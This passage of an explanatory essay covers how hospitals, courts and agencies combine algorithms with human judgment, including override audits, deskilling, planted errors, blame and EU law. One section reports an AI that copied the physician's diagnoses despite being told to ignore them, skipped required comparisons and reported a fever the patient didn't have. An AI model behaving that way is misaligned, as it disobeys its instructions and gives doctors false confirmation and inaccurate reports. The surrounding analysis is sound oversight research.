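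The trial did not establish which order is better. The three-point difference had an interval from about −2 to 8, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1 to 16).

This result fits the evidence that people defer more when they see an algorithm's answer first, because deference helps when the algorithm is much more accurate than they are. A hospital should therefore be more willing to show the algorithm's answer first when its doctors seldom catch the algorithm's errors.

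Asking the physician to answer first also influenced the AI. In a sample of 29 cases where the AI had received the physician's answer, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48%. In 29 matching cases where the AI had gone first, this happened in 3%. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's answer but didn't reliably do so.

An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnosis gives her no new evidence, but she may take it as confirmation. In the averaging formula, this repetition raises the correlation between their errors. The hospital can prevent this by running the AI on the notes alone, storing the result, and showing it to the doctor only after she has recorded her own answer.

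The AI's advice sometimes made the physicians perform worse. After they saw its analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician went first, and in one case it reported a fever that the patient didn't have.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a field experiment with a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of workers discuss reports of possible maltreatment and decide which families to investigate. The teams received an algorithm's risk score for only some families, chosen at random. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced children's later hospitalisations for injuries by around 30%.

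The experiment measured harm to children, which the agency exists to prevent, rather than investigations and placements, which an algorithm may itself influence. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other important facts in the report. If so, the score helped by summarising the family's records, while the workers dealt with what the caller had said. The improvement didn't come from the teams simply investigating the families with the highest scores.

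Injuries that put a child in hospital are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and one agency's teams may not be typical. The explanation based on the teams' notes is less certain than the effect itself, because the experiment randomised access to the score, not what the workers talked about. The experiment is still a useful counterexample to the trials that used written cases. The teams had contextual information that the algorithm lacked and time to discuss it.

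### Matching the arrangement to the decision

These arrangements can be combined. For the man with chest pain, the doctor could rate his story, and a formula could combine her rating with his age, tracing and blood result. She could then override the total if she found a report of a blocked artery. The hospital could send patients whose total is close to the 10% threshold to a senior doctor, if its records show that senior doctors judge such patients better than the formula does.

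The table below gives the conditions that favour each arrangement. A hospital can check the conditions on accuracy and errors using its joint table of which cases the clinicians and the algorithm each got right.

| Arrangement | Who is more accurate | How far errors overlap | Contextual information | Time and volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person rates and the formula combines | The formula, once it has the person's ratings | Matters little, since there is only one prediction | Common, and of a kind that a person can rate | Many similar cases, with time to rate each one |
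| Averaging | Similar accuracy, or nobody knows who is better | Little | Modest, and spread over many cases | Time for a separate estimate in every case |
| Deferral | Each is better at a kind of case that someone can identify in advance | Little, because they fail on different kinds of case | Concentrated in those cases | High volume and few experts |
| A second reader for risky cases | The algorithm ranks risk well, but nobody trusts it to decide alone | Little enough for one reader to catch some of the algorithm's misses | Not needed | Very high volume, and a service that already uses two readers |
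| Advice to a person who decides | Similar accuracy, or a person who can tell when the algorithm is wrong | Little | Important, and different from case to case | Lower volume, with time to check and discuss |
| The algorithm decides, with overrides for clear exceptions | The algorithm, on nearly every kind of case | A lot, so the person corrects few errors | Rare but decisive | High volume or very little time |

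## Keeping the arrangement sound after it starts

Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses for its chest-pain patients, the evidence behind the choice will go out of date. Doctors leave, the laboratory changes its blood test, and the software company updates the score. As staff get used to the algorithm, they may also check it less carefully or get worse at judging patients without it. The hospital can notice these changes only if it has kept the right records from the start.

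### What to record

For each patient, the hospital needs five things:

| Record | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The doctor's view before she sees the score | How accurate she is without the score, and whether the score changes her mind |
| The score, with its inputs and software version | How accurate the formula is alone, and whether an error began with a wrong input |
| The final decision | Whether the doctor does better with the score than either would alone |
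| The reason for any override | Which kinds of reason tend to be right |
| The outcome a month later | Who was right |

Institutions often leave out the first item. Without it, no one can tell from the record whether a doctor who agreed with the score reached the same conclusion herself or copied it.

The override rate is easier to collect, but it is not very informative by itself. A rate near zero suggests that nobody is checking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate doesn't show that the checking is good, and recommends also reading individual cases and recording how long reviewers spent on them. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

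When a doctor overrides the algorithm, they have to write down the reason before anyone knows the outcome, and the reason has to be specific enough to check. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges could reject a bail recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," to a court officer on the phone. "Flight risk" only restates the decision, whereas an auditor could check a reason like "missed two hearings in Ohio last year."

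### Auditing the overrides

Suppose that both kinds of error are equally bad, so overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. In an invented audit, a hospital looks up 200 overrides and finds that the formula was wrong in 90 of them, or 45%. The overrides seem to have done slightly more harm than good. But the 95% interval for a share *w* measured on *n* cases is roughly

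*w* ± 1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*) ÷ *n*),

which runs from about 38% to 52%. It includes 50%, so the hospital can't rule out that the overrides broke even or helped slightly. With 400 overrides and the same share, the interval would run from 40.1% to 49.9%, which just excludes break-even. For one doctor with 40 overrides it would run from about 30% to 60%, so a year's records will rarely show whether she in particular should override less.

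Recording the doctor's reasons can make the same 200 cases more informative. Suppose that in 30 of them she cited a document the formula hadn't used, and the formula was wrong in 27. In the other 170 she cited a general impression, and the formula was wrong in 63, or 37%, with an interval of about 30% to 44%, which is well below break-even. The hospital could then keep overrides based on unused documents and discourage those based on general impressions. It should choose the categories before looking at the outcomes, because someone who tries enough categories will find one that looks bad by chance.

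If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital also has to assess the overrides in each direction separately. Suppose half of the 200 sent home patients whom the formula would have kept, and the formula was wrong about 80 of them. The doctors avoided 80 unnecessary stays but missed 20 heart attacks, a net harm equal to 100 unnecessary stays. The other half kept patients whom the formula would have sent home, and the formula was wrong about 10. Those overrides prevented 10 misses but caused 90 unnecessary stays, so they broke even. The overall figure is still 45%, which doesn't show that all the net harm came from the discharges.

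Selective labels weaken an audit more than a small sample does. Suppose a court reviews 200 overrides, and in 80 of them the judge detained someone the formula would have released. Nobody can observe whether those 80 people would have come back for trial. If the formula was wrong in 54 of the other 120 cases, its error rate across all 200 could be anything from 27% to 67%. Collecting ten times as many cases would not narrow that range. The court would need to compare lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

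### Whether people lose the skill to check

An audit can show that overrides have become less accurate without showing why. The doctors may be out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched in case something went wrong. Operators who no longer ran the plant by hand got worse at it, yet they had to take over when conditions were unusual and the task was hardest. They were also bad at watching, because people can't pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may require the most spending on training.

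The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

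Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they took. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and that AI made up for only part of the loss.

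The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates fell most, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections, including that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. This is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than it seems, because a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first. The short period is a better reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI, but it would be equally surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma that quickly. If the effect is real, it is more likely a lapse of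 attention in people who had come to expect help, which should be easier to reverse.

Later research has not confirmed the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which need no laboratory confirmation.

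| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | The same | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a fall as large as the 31% estimated for Poland, but it can't rule out a smaller one or show whether doctors missed more of the smallest growths.

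*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked its doctors for three years. Their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. Like the Polish doctors, they switched between working with and without AI, so switching alone doesn't seem to cause a decline.

None of these studies followed people who had never learned to work without AI. Unlike experienced doctors, such people would have no earlier skill to return to. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the concern that ultrasound trainees might never acquire the skill they need to notice that the AI is wrong, but it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of lost skill among ultrasound operators.

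### Unaided practice and planted errors

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the Polish study in a letter with the same title, recommending regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They point out that doctors who spend less attention on spotting growths may spend more on other parts of the examination, so a fall in one skill isn't necessarily a loss overall. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, developed through a formal expert consensus process, also sets requirements for maintaining competence. None of the studies described here is a trial comparing doctors who had unaided sessions with doctors who didn't, so the main support for such sessions is the general observation that people keep skills by using them.

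If the AI helps, patients seen in unaided sessions get worse care. In the second Polish period, doctors found adenomas in 2.9 more patients per 100 with AI than without. If that difference is real and a clinic switches the AI off for a tenth of its patients, it will miss adenomas in about three more patients for every 1,000 it examines overall. That may be acceptable if it keeps doctors competent, but a department that reads stored images can avoid the problem because its doctors can practise on old cases.

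A hospital that records each doctor's judgment before she sees the score already gives her some practice without it, and can track her unaided accuracy from month to month. This measurement is imperfect because a doctor who knows the score is coming may put less effort into her first answer.

A hospital can test whether staff check an algorithm's scores by planting errors in them. Suppose a real score is seriously wrong for one patient in 200. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients a year will meet about five such errors, too few to measure what share she catches. If the hospital plants 50 errors across its doctors' cases and they catch 35, it can estimate that they catch 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 83%. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener they were fake. In a hospital, the software would have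 to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

There is some evidence that people check a computer's advice more after seeing it make errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. People whose training had included wrong diagnoses checked the computer's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This small laboratory study covered only training, so it doesn't show that planting errors in daily work has a lasting benefit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies by planting flaws in that work, and reports that nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers.

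Planted errors could also do harm. They may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the staff look more careful than they are. If there are too many, doctors may start to reject good advice.

### Who takes the blame

People consider which option is best for the patient or the defendant, but also what will happen to themselves if it goes wrong. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this second concern makes bail decisions harsher because only mistaken releases ever come to light.

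Albright tested whether an algorithm's recommendation changes this calculation. Kentucky judges set bail by phone, and an officer could tell them whether a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If a recommendation works only by telling judges about risk, this one should have made no difference to judges who already knew the risk level.

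Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate risk (a score of 13) and high risk (a score of 14), who had nearly the same risk. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were already 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because of the milder label. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. This increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off.

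That figure slightly overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already considered it by comparing decisions on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any gap in lenient decisions came from the risk label. The gap was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

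She explains this through blame. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining > chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

is false, that is, when the right-hand side is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that money bail leads to detention half the time, that detaining someone costs the judge one unit, and that a visible mistake costs her four. She will require money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, she will do so only above 25%. As Albright told McKay, after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature."

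Her data can't measure blame directly. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason. The study provides stronger evidence that a recommendation has an effect beyond the prediction than evidence of what causes that effect.

Judges can also cite risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) found this in interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts.

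If the hospital's doctors keep too many low-risk patients because they fear blame, Albright's finding implies that an explicit recommendation to discharge, for which the hospital accepts responsibility, might change more decisions than a more accurate score would. But protection from blame gives doctors less reason to check the score, so it could increase automation bias. The hospital also has to justify its threshold for recommending discharge. Kentucky's cut-off for recommending release covered 90% of defendants, whereas a cut-off matching judges' existing decisions would have covered only those scoring below 4.

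Blame can also shift from the system to its human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the public blame fell on the operators, although the design of the automation had helped to confuse them.

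Kentucky's judges had a legislature that openly took responsibility for the recommendation, while Elish's operators had the last formal control over a system that other people had designed. A doctor who must approve 60 patients' scores an hour is in the operators' position, because her signature makes her responsible for errors she has little time to catch. *LAAF* (2026) distinguishes this ceremonial sign-off from a review in which someone examines the evidence, and notes that real review depends on whether an institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override. If the hospital won't give her the time and authority to disagree, the hospital should accept responsibility for the decision.

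### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

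In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything.

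The Court set no figure for how strong the influence must be. An institution that keeps the five records could show how often its staff depart from a score and why, which would be better evidence of a human decision than a signature.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

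These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A points table that a committee wrote and a clerk adds up probably isn't an AI system under the Act, even if doctors rely on it as heavily as they would on one.

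Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, given how physicians with 20 hours of AI training performed when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets more demanding conditions for oversight under both laws: overseers should train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and overriding it shouldn't hurt their careers if their employer measures speed. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects that Article 14 focuses on the relationship between the system and one designated person. She argues that professionals develop the knowledge they need for oversight by working together, and that a confident-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague.

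### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, some of which forbid decisions made solely by computer while others require that a person have discretion or a meaningful role. He argues that:

1. These policies assume that people can recognise an algorithm's errors and correct them.
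2. Experiments and field studies show that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore don't prevent the harm they are meant to prevent.
4. They also make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard and hold that person responsible when something goes wrong.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any part in the decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

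The second step holds for many arrangements but not all. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County noticed when a glitch produced wrong scores, and in three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors working with AI did better than either doctors or AI alone. This fits Green's proposal, since he asks for evidence about the particular arrangement. For AI agents in companies, *READY or Not* (2026) similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

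An arrangement that worked in a trial and was approved before use may stop working when the staff or the cases change, so an agency would need to update its evidence with records of actual decisions.

Defenders of human review can also argue that, besides catching errors, it gives people a way to contest a decision. Article 22 connects human intervention with the right to do so. Reviewing an appeal is also easier than monitoring a stream of recommendations, because the person appealing often supplies a fact that was missing from the original decision.

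This reply justifies a good appeals process but not routine sign-off, in which the reviewer usually doesn't hear from the person affected. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that the number of appeals is a poor measure of whether the process works, since people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. It recommends checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, whether the same error recurs, and whether someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the case.

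Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit and 5% of them appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 950 people still go without the money. The agency would have to use the 50 appeals to find the fault in the algorithm, then reopen the other cases itself.
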